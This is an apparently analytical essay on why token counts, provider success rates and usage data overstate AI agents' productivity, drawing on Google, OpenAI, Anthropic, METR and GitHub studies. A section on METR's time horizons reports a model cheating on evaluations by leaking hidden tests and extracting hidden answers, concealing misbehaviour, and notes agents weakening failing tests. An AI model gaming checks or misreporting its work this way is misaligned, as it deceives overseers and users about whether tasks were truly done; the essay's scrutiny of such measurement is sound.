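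Token totals can also fall while the work stays the same. An agent that summarizes its progress after 50 steps and continues from a fresh 20,000-token record reads 6.9 million tokens over a hundred steps instead of 11.9 million. A provider that introduced this feature would see slower token growth even though its product had improved.

Shopify has seen agents use tokens by mistake. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, said in *The Pulse*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that the company can cut off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day. The employee can renew it if the spending was deliberate. These cut-offs have caught "runaway agents" and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure. A provider's total doesn't distinguish a runaway agent's tokens from any others.

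### What Google's totals count

Google has published two different token totals, one for all its products and one for customers who connect their own software to its models through an API.

| Reported for | What Google counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | All products | 980 trillion a month |
| October 2025 | All products | over 1.3 quadrillion a month |
| Third quarter of 2025 | API | 7 billion a minute |
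| Fourth quarter of 2025 | API | over 10 billion a minute |
| First quarter of 2026 | API | 16 billion a minute |
| Second quarter of 2026 | API | about 22 billion a minute |
| Third quarter of 2026 | API | nearly 32 billion a minute |

The totals for all products come from the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which described them as covering "all our surfaces". That presumably includes AI summaries that appear in search results without anyone asking for them. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) collects the API series, and Alphabet announced the latest value in that series on 28 October. The API total covers Google's own models and "direct API use by our customers", according to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*.

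Google's API figures are per minute and its all-product figures are per month, which makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. In autumn 2025 the API processed seven billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion in 30 days, which was less than a quarter of the total for all products. API traffic later grew more than fourfold, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or just under 1.4 quadrillion in 30 days. Comparing that with the all-product total of 1.3 quadrillion for October 2025 would wrongly suggest that Google's token use had hardly grown in a year.

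Even the fourfold growth is weak evidence of the amount of work. Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*, does not split the total into input, cached input and output, or into chatbots and agents. If Google's customers had run the same number of agent jobs all year, but the typical job had gone from 50 steps to 100, their token use would have grown 3.4-fold. This example is hypothetical, but Google's total can't distinguish it from a large increase in the number of jobs.

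Pichai also reported that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. In autumn 2025, Google had reported nearly 150 customers, with "approximately" a trillion each. A trillion tokens is only about 84,000 of the hundred-step jobs above. A company with 1,000 developers would process a trillion tokens in a year if each developer ran one such job every three working days, assuming that Google counts cached input. As with the share of users above eight hours, steady growth across all customers moves more of them past a fixed threshold every quarter.

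### Codex's share of output tokens

Johnston and colleagues count only output tokens, so re-reading doesn't affect the comparison. Codex generated 16.5% of the combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens among individual users, 63.3% among organizational users and 99.8% among OpenAI's own staff.

Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex, so Codex must have generated at least about 20 times as much output per Codex user as ChatGPT did per ChatGPT user. Among organizational users, 17.3% of whom had used Codex, the ratio was about 10.

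Part of the gap exists because the heaviest users are the ones who take up Codex. An agent also writes more than a chatbot to reach the same result, since it generates plans, commands and checks as well as the answer. If a chatbot answers a question in 600 tokens and an agent uses 6,000, someone who splits her questions evenly between them would generate 91% of her output tokens with the agent. A majority of tokens therefore doesn't show that most tasks, or most of the work, have moved to Codex.

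#### The average engineer and the pooled total

The paper reports that the average engineer at outside companies generated 26.8% of their output tokens on Codex, yet Codex accounted for 88.3% of all output tokens generated by these engineers.

The first number is the average of each engineer's share, so every engineer counts equally. The second adds up everyone's tokens before dividing, so an engineer who generates thirty times as many tokens counts thirty times as much. Johnston and colleagues explain that the average is low mainly because many engineers don't use Codex at all, while the rest use it heavily.

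A hypothetical company with 100 engineers comes close to both numbers. Seventy-two of them use only ChatGPT and generate 100,000 output tokens each, for a total of 7.2 million. The other 28 generate 3 million each, for a total of 84 million, 96% of it on Codex.

- **Average engineer:** (28 × 96% + 72 × 0%) / 100 = 26.9%
- **Pooled total:** 80.6 million / 91.2 million = 88.4%

If ten of the engineers who use only ChatGPT move 96% of their use to Codex without generating more tokens, the average rises to 36.5%, but the pooled share barely changes, from 88.4% to 89.5%. If instead the 28 heavy users double their output, the pooled share rises to 92% and the average doesn't change. So the average better shows how far Codex has spread among engineers, while the pooled share shows how much of the computing goes to Codex.

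Legal staff at outside companies show the same pattern, with agents' share of tokens at 1.9% for the average user and 17.6% for the pooled total. A small number of them generate most of the agent tokens, so it would be wrong to conclude that lawyers do nearly a fifth of their AI work with agents.

#### Growth per employee at OpenAI

From November 2025 to June 2026, monthly output tokens grew 13-fold for the median OpenAI employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. The increase was at least tenfold in every job function. These are medians, so a few extreme users can't have caused the growth. The figures also cover ChatGPT and Codex together, so the growth didn't come from people moving the same number of tokens from one product to the other.

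But these increases can come from people moving the same tasks from chat to agents. If a chatbot drafts a contract clause in 600 tokens, and an agent uses 7,800 to search earlier contracts, draft the clause twice and check it, output has grown 13-fold, but the lawyer still has one clause, though it may be a better one. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the growth partly reflects the move from chat to agents. However, they introduce these numbers in their abstract with the claim that "output has grown rapidly", and elsewhere they describe output volume as measuring "the amount of AI-mediated work users generate". The token counts support the first claim only if "output" means text. The 50-fold increase doesn't show that researchers are doing 50 times as much research.

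### When companies ranked their staff by tokens

A Meta employee built a leaderboard on the company's intranet that ranked staff by token use. According to a report by The Information, which Gergely quotes, the leaderboard drew on data for more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250, who competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days.

That is about 1.4 billion tokens a minute, roughly a twelfth of the traffic Google reported for its entire API in the first quarter of 2026, although the two companies may not count the same things. It is also about 700 million tokens per employee. If Meta counted cached input, an employee could use that many in a month by running 60 of the hundred-step jobs above, or about two a day. So the total alone doesn't prove that anyone was wasting tokens.

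The cost is also uncertain. Gergely calculated that 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and guessed that Meta might pay $100 million or more after discounts. The $900 million estimate works out to about $15 per million tokens. With the mix of tokens in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an average token costs between a quarter and a third as much as a fresh input token, so fresh input would have to cost at least $45 per million, far above ordinary list prices. The estimate therefore probably charges full price for much of the cached input.

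The better evidence of waste comes from Meta engineers, who told Gergely that those at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, as anyone could see from their prompts, and that many developers ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result. One said that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages. A day after The Information published the total, Gergely confirmed that Meta had taken the leaderboard down, following criticism on social media. He suspects that the company had realised how much waste the leaderboard caused. One long-serving engineer thought instead that Meta had wanted more usage all along, because records of real coding work could help train its next model.

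Microsoft has had an internal leaderboard since January. An engineer there admitted to inflating their usage for fear of being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to use, and gave it jobs that would have been quicker to do by hand.

Salesforce set a target for spending rather than tokens. A small program on employees' Macs showed their spending and the company's expected minimum, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Employees could also look up any colleague's spending. An engineer described developers checking their colleagues' totals, working out what would put them slightly above average and spending that much, sometimes on projects unrelated to their jobs. Measuring spending accounts for the lower price of cached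 tokens, but it doesn't stop people from spending for the sake of appearances.

These accounts come from a handful of unnamed engineers, so they show that people inflated their usage, but not how much of the total was inflated. Gergely attributes a "large part" of Meta's spending to this inflation, but a few interviews can't support that claim.

This inflation also affects providers' usage figures. When the Microsoft engineer has an agent build a prototype and then discards it, the provider still records the tokens and runtime. Under OpenAI's method for estimating task length, a large enough prototype would also count as a day-long task.

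### What token counts are good for

A company can learn something from tracking tokens, as Shopify did. It built a leaderboard in 2025, when many developers had yet to try AI tools seriously, and Gergely thinks it worked well as an early push. Thawar talked to the top spenders about what they were doing, which would have made pointless spending embarrassing. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that staff wouldn't compete to top it. Thawar was also more interested in who had the highest cost per token than in who spent the most overall, because developers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work.

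Tokens are also a good measure of early adoption in a group that starts near zero. When a legal team goes from almost no Codex tokens to millions, it is clear without a model judge that its members have started using the tool. The count becomes less informative once most of the team uses agents, because further growth may only mean longer runs.

Token counts are necessary for managing costs and capacity, because a provider has to know how much text its servers process and a customer has to predict its bill. Pichai told investors in July that Google was still short of computing capacity. Under those conditions, the number of tokens Google processes reflects how much it can supply and underestimates how much customers would have used.

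However, budgets need separate counts for each kind of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that tokens and cost are nearly equivalent under one price list, but that the conversion depends on the provider. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves more generally that changing the ratio of output price to input price can change which of two tasks costs more. Suppose task A reads 1 million tokens and writes 10,000, while task B reads 200,000 and writes 100,000. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, A costs 50% more than B. If it costs ten times as much, B costs about 9% more than A. The ranking flips at a ratio of about nine.

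### Price per token and price per finished task

Falling token prices don't necessarily make AI work cheaper, because the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. If the price falls by 40% in a year and the tokens per task double, the task costs 20% more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast token prices fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Tracking the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do with software, gives a fall of about 7% a year. But this method misses improvements in quality, because new models often arrive at about the same price as the weaker ones they replace. When Zhu used benchmark scores to estimate the price of a given level of quality, the fall was about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

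The first version of the paper, also from 2026, reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu has since withdrawn that result, so anyone citing the paper should check which version they have.

The withdrawal resulted from how Zhu calculated the price of a task. Zhu multiplied each model's posted price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had measured those tokens only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu applied the counts to every earlier month, so 66% of the observations combined an old price with a later token count. Three ways of calculating the trend gave an annual rise of 36%, a rise of 120% and a fall of 38%, and the uncertainty range of each included no change. Zhu concludes that answering the question requires token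 counts measured every month.

The calculation also covers only output tokens. In the agent runs priced at Kimi K3's rates, input made up about half the cost, and that half grows fastest as jobs get longer. Even exact monthly counts of output tokens would therefore miss much of why an agent's work might become more expensive. If prices fell 40%, the hundred-step job in the earlier example would still cost 70% more than the fifty-step job did at the old prices.

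In the opposite direction, Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The estimate uses the cheapest combination of model and settings that reaches each level. This measures well what a careful buyer could pay, but many customers use the newest model at its default settings and may not see that saving. Zhu's data can't test the estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a level.

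A price per finished task also has to account for failed runs. On one of the five coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents that received only the original problem description solved it 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. If users repeat failed runs until one succeeds, the low setting takes about 2.1 runs per solution, so it is cheaper only if each run costs less than about 47% of a high-effort run. Including the cost of the time spent noticing failed runs would lower that threshold further.

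## Which work was finished, and what it was worth

To estimate what an agent's work was worth, we need to know whether the agent finished it. OpenAI's estimates of request length count every request in full, whether or not the agent completed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published success rates elsewhere, but both used a model to judge which tasks succeeded. Even a successful task can be worth far less than the hours a person would have needed for it, because people give agents tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

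### Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a person working alone and decide whether Claude had completed it. Claude judged 67% of the conversations and 49% of the API records successful. Among the conversations, the success rate was 61% for software development and 78% for help with everyday life.

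The study matched the transcripts to work tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and averaged success and task length for each task. In the API data, success fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and a straight line through the results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell more slowly, and the line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. Chat users can correct Claude along the way, whereas each API record contains only one request and one reply.

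Appel and colleagues compare the 3.5 hours with METR's time horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. But METR gives every model the same tasks, while customers choose what to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates what Claude can do. If they give a better model harder versions of the same tasks, the rate may not rise.

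The line also describes categories of tasks rather than individual requests. The average API record would take a person 1.7 hours, and at that length the line is above 50% success, yet the overall success rate is 49%. The chart appears to weight every O*NET task equally, while the overall rate weights every record equally. The ten most common tasks make up 32% of API traffic, so low success on a few of them, such as fixing software errors, could explain the gap. For the same reason, the line doesn't show how often a typical 3.5-hour request succeeds.

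The line falls by only about three percentage points per hour, so small errors by the judge matter. If Claude overestimates its success rate by five points at every length, the true crossing point is about two hours. To check Claude's verdicts on chats, Anthropic compared them with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts that came with user feedback. For API traffic, it had to use internal and synthetic examples. It calls its measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact.

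### What the failures did to a forecast

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that widespread use of current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. The method sums the logarithm of the speed-up on each task, weighted by the task's share of wages. Appel and colleagues reproduced the 1.8 points, then multiplied each task's log speed-up by its success rate. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with the chat data and 1.0 with the API data. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* slightly overstates the cuts, which are a third and 44%.

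For the average chat, Claude estimated that the task would take 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, a 12-fold speed-up. The adjustment multiplies the natural logarithm of this speed-up, about 2.49, by the 67% success rate. The result is 1.67, which corresponds to an adjusted speed-up of 5.3.

One justification in the report is that people may use Claude only for the parts of a task where it works. But people often discover a failure only after trying. If they then do the whole task by hand, the average time is 15.4 minutes plus 33% of 186 minutes, or 77 minutes, and the speed-up is only 2.4. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the adjustment is mild.

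Other choices change the forecast at least as much.

| Assumption | Added productivity growth, points per year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks that AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Bottlenecks, adjusted for success | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers can easily switch to the tasks that AI speeds up | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, including rare tasks | about 5 |

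The last row concerns which tasks to include. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in their sample of a million. Counting every task with at least 15 appearances would have raised the forecast to about 5 points. They chose 200 because that cutoff reproduced the 1.8 points from the earlier study, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't confirm the 1.8 figure.

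### Successes that needed a person

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded at its own researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several bands of task length. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention.

A task can still be a success when a person intervenes, as when a researcher answers one question and gets back a day's work. However, the success rate then measures a person and an agent working together, while METR's time horizon measures an agent alone. If agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 tasks and people had stepped in on 22 of those 40, the agents would have finished only 18 without help. The number of interventions also doesn't distinguish a one-word answer from an hour of repairs.

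OpenAI's classifier looked for a ground-truth outcome for each task, and the published success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 35 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The reported rate could easily be too high, because an abandoned job may not leave as clear a record as merged code.

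Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some may have meant work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check. The models have improved since then, but OpenAI's figure suggests that people were still steering much of the longer work a year later.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

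In METR's tests, a program scores each attempt, so nobody has to infer success from a conversation. METR still has to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by breaking the rules. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

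METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules.

| How a cheating attempt counts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same attempts by the same model can therefore give a horizon of a day and a half of work or of many weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The 71-hour figure has such a wide interval because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

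An invented example shows why the rule has so much effect. A model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. On the logistic curve from the example of the accountant's agent, those rates imply horizons of about 5, 16 and 48 hours.

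Real customers rarely have a hidden test suite or a written list of forbidden methods. If an agent makes a failing test pass by weakening the test, the user may type "looks good", and a model judge that reads the transcript will record a success. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol conceal misbehaviour, so an agent's own account is weak evidence that it finished the job. Nobody knows how much undetected cheating there is in the success rates that providers report.

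### Three kinds of uplift

Even when an agent finishes a task, the work may be worth little. A May 2026 note from METR separates three measures of how much AI raises a person's productivity.

- **Uplift on old tasks:** how many times longer a person's typical tasks from before AI take without it than with it.
- **Uplift on new tasks:** the same ratio for the tasks the person does now that AI is available.
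- **Uplift in value:** how much more valuable the person's output is with AI than without it, if they can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests that each take an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She spends half her day on documents and half on pull requests before and after she starts using AI.

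| | Documents | Pull requests | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 hours | 8 hours |

The uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6, or 33%, and the uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8, or 50%. The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests can make up for a shortage of documents. As an illustration, METR defines value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. By that formula, the value of her output rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

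The uplift in value lies between the other two because she chose each mix of tasks over others she could have done. With AI, her old tasks take six hours, so in eight hours she could have done a third more of each. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and the value of her work has risen by at least 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so she could have done two thirds of each in a day. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so that mix was worth at least two thirds of her new output, and the value of her work has risen by at most 50%.

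The bounds are this close because AI only halved the time a pull request takes. In METR's more extreme case, AI cuts that time from five hours to one, while a document still takes one hour. She goes from writing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to writing four of each.

- **Old tasks:** 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, an uplift of 67%.
- **New tasks:** 24 hours without AI and 8 with it, an uplift of 200%.
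- **Value:** from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of 124%.

Someone who looks only at the engineer's current tasks would conclude that she has become three times as productive, but her output is worth a little more than twice as much as before. Usage data from AI companies have the same problem because they record only the tasks that people hand over now. They also omit the work she still does without AI, which makes the overstatement worse.

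### When the order breaks down

The ordering assumes that the engineer divides her time to get the most value and knows how much AI speeds up each task. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), which gives the mathematics behind METR's note, also assumes that doubling every kind of output doubles the total value. Without that assumption, "a third more of everything" may not be worth a third more.

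The measures differ only because the engineer switches between tasks. If each pull request needs exactly one document and is useless without it, the engineer writes five and a third of each with AI, and all three uplifts are 33%.

People also choose tasks for reasons other than value. METR lists several, including mistaken beliefs about how much AI helps and time invested in learning a new tool, and warns that they can reverse the ordering. Suppose AI slows the engineer down, so that a pull request takes her 75 minutes instead of an hour. Because her company ranks staff by AI use, she spends six hours a day on pull requests and two on documents.

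Her old tasks now take nine hours instead of eight, an uplift of −11%. She now writes two documents and 4.8 pull requests, which would have taken 6.8 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is −15%. By METR's formula, her value has fallen by 23%, a larger drop than either bound. In a company like that, the uplift on old tasks is no longer a lower bound on the uplift in value.

### Cheap work of little value

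METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has cut the time it takes, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them, who began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would once have taken him months. Earlier tools had already reduced that time, but he still hadn't thought the apps worth building, so they can't have been worth very much to him.

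We can quantify the gain with the same reasoning. An analyst needs ten hours to build a dashboard by hand. In a given month, the first dashboard would be worth nine hours of her time, the second six, the third four, the fourth two and the fifth half an hour, so she builds none. With an agent, each takes her one hour, so she builds four.

The time savings on her new tasks are 4 × 9 = 36 hours. But the four dashboards are worth 21 hours to her and take her four to build, so she gains 17 hours. If they had been worth 2, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 hours, she would still have built four and the time savings would still have been 36 hours, but she would have gained only 2.5 hours.

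Cunningham and Whitfill prove a general bound on the gain. Suppose a task takes time t⁰ without AI and t¹ with it, and a person does x⁰ such tasks without AI and x¹ with it. If value can be counted in hours, the gain lies between (t⁰ − t¹)x⁰ and (t⁰ − t¹)x¹, summed over all tasks. For the dashboards, that is between 0 and 36 hours. When x⁰ is close to zero, the upper bound can exceed the true gain by any factor. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national output grows only modestly, but they give no data on how common such tasks are.

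Substitution can also happen inside a category of work, and METR applies this point to Anthropic's forecast. The 2025 version assumed that Claude makes tasks worth 11% of wages five times faster, for a total gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times faster than a person, but the O*NET category covers all of a translator's reading and rewriting, including work that nobody would give to a chatbot.

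If only a fifth of the old work in each category became five times faster, each category would be about 1.2 times faster overall, and the total gain would be about 2%. The one fifth is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. Appel and colleagues' later forecasts also treat every task in an O*NET category as equally sped up, so adjusting them for success or bottlenecks doesn't solve this problem.

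### Seven people at METR

METR used its own Claude Code transcripts to estimate time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13 for seven of its technical staff. Each factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became.

One reason is that people hand over work they would otherwise have left undone. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests from the sessions and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If they were worth nothing, a factor of 10 would shrink to 5.3. They were presumably worth something, so the true figure for that person would be higher, but still well below 10.

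Another reason is that coding with an agent is only part of the job. In METR's illustration, a researcher who has an uplift of 4 during four hours of coding and no benefit during four hours of meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5. A person who also saves a lot of time with a chat assistant could have an overall uplift above the coding figure, though METR's author considers that unlikely for these seven.

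The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel probably raises the factor. It may also produce more low-value work, because people have usually started the most important job before they look for a third one to hand over.

In Anthropic's staff survey, respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic's examples are documentation, tests, interactive dashboards, larger versions of existing projects and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Some of this work is valuable, and a test that catches a serious error may be worth more than anything else the engineer did that month. The time these tasks would have taken without Claude is therefore a poor measure of their worth.

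The survey and METR's eight pull requests don't measure quite the same thing. The 27% is a share of assisted work that people estimated from memory, while the 47% is one person's share of the hours a judge estimated. Both figures come from organisations with many people who study AI and may be unusually willing to try things out.

### From lines of code to software that people use

Studying finished products is one way to avoid estimating value from time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code. It combines their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used its coding tool, GitHub Copilot. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have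 used AI without leaving a public trace.

The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase gets smaller at each step from commits to a finished product.

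| Output | With all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These are averages of each developer's own percentage change, and the change was larger for less active developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. So the total amount of code on GitHub may not have grown by 180%.

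Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each step needs both the previous step's output and human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to build. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

Suppose that, at first, 1% more of either input raises output by half a percent. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, the next step produces [0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21 times as much. With unlimited code, it produces only 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26 times as much.

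They also examined four software sources: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps fails to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people need time to find them, and it isn't possible to tell which from these data.

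The study covers only public code, so it leaves out the internal tools and business systems that many companies build with agents. The 30% figure for releases also comes only from developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool. About 3,000 of the 41,000 adopters of one version of Codex had done so. The figure would exclude someone who used an agent to release their first program, although the marketplace counts would include their app.

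### A company that doubled its pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technical chief told staff in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. Developers who were active in early 2025 averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

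Other things changed at the company over those months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same period among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods give increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the gains from AI grow as people use the tools more, and that the stricter methods wrongly attribute this growth to other changes over time.

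Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, which was a count of pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain.

However, bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in code that AI had written. If an agent adds a bug in one pull request and removes it in the next, the pull request count rises by two. Their checks are evidence against gaming, but they write that the checks "do not show the value of the added code".

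The additional code also made a merge weaker evidence that a person had checked the change. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common, but it doesn't rule out the code slowly becoming harder to maintain.

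*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. Epoch AI's method treats merging as evidence that a person accepted the work, and that evidence gets weaker as fewer people read the code before merging it.

The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request went from less than $2 to about $19. That is little next to an engineer's pay, but the cost can become significant. At OpenAI, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day by mid-August 2026, and the top tenth more than $7,000. METR's three uplifts compare people's hours and leave out these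 costs.

### Whether the benefits are only late

Those who expect large gains can reply that firms need time to reorganize. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that heavy investment in computers had not shown up in productivity statistics. According to He et al., the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed how they worked, taught workers new skills and let more of them make decisions.

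Their own company fits this pattern to some extent. Three months after a developer adopted AI, output was 1.51 times its earlier level, rising to 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. But the developers who used the tools most may have done so because they had more to do, and the company has no comparable record of whether its customers benefited.

Demirer and colleagues could easily have missed a delayed effect. Their main comparison follows developers for 30 weeks after adoption, but this company needed ten months. A useful app can also take more than three months to find its audience.

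A lag could explain any disappointing result, however, so the argument is testable only if it implies something specific, such as more of the additional code turning into releases as firms adapt. The three generations of tools allow a rough test. With autocomplete, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%, a quarter as much. With all three generations, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, only a sixth as much.

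That doesn't suggest firms are catching up, but it isn't strong evidence against a lag either. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and were much more active than the agent users, and the agents were less than a year old when most of the developers in the study adopted them.

The reorganization would also have to include the steps that people still do by hand. The company in He and colleagues' study replaced much of its human review with automated review in less than a year, so firms can remove a bottleneck quickly when they want to. Bottlenecks in deciding what to build and persuading customers to use it may take longer to remove. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and limit the pace of progress.

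## Evidence from outside the provider

Only OpenAI has the requests needed to recalculate the share of Codex users who ask for more than a day's work. Outsiders have to use other evidence, such as public code, customers' logs, experiments and surveys. This evidence can't replace the requests, and some of it comes from companies with products of their own to sell. But it can show whether people finish more work with agents, and roughly how many people use them.

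### One repository and 41 engineers

Epoch AI used the public repository where OpenAI develops its Codex software to estimate how much Codex developers get done in a day. It kept 41 of the 497 accounts that had contributed, those that GitHub lists as collaborators with write access. For each person and day, it added up the hours that its three model judges had estimated for merged pull requests.

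The result is a count of contributor-days. A contributor-day is one person on one day with recorded work on a change that was eventually merged. Epoch AI calculated the share of those days in which the work would have taken at least 24 hours unaided, which is more than anyone could do in a day and still sleep. I calculated the last column below from its percentages.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more (90% interval) | 24 hours or more (90% interval) | Days at 24 hours or more |
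|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) | 6 |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) | 47 |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) | 69 |

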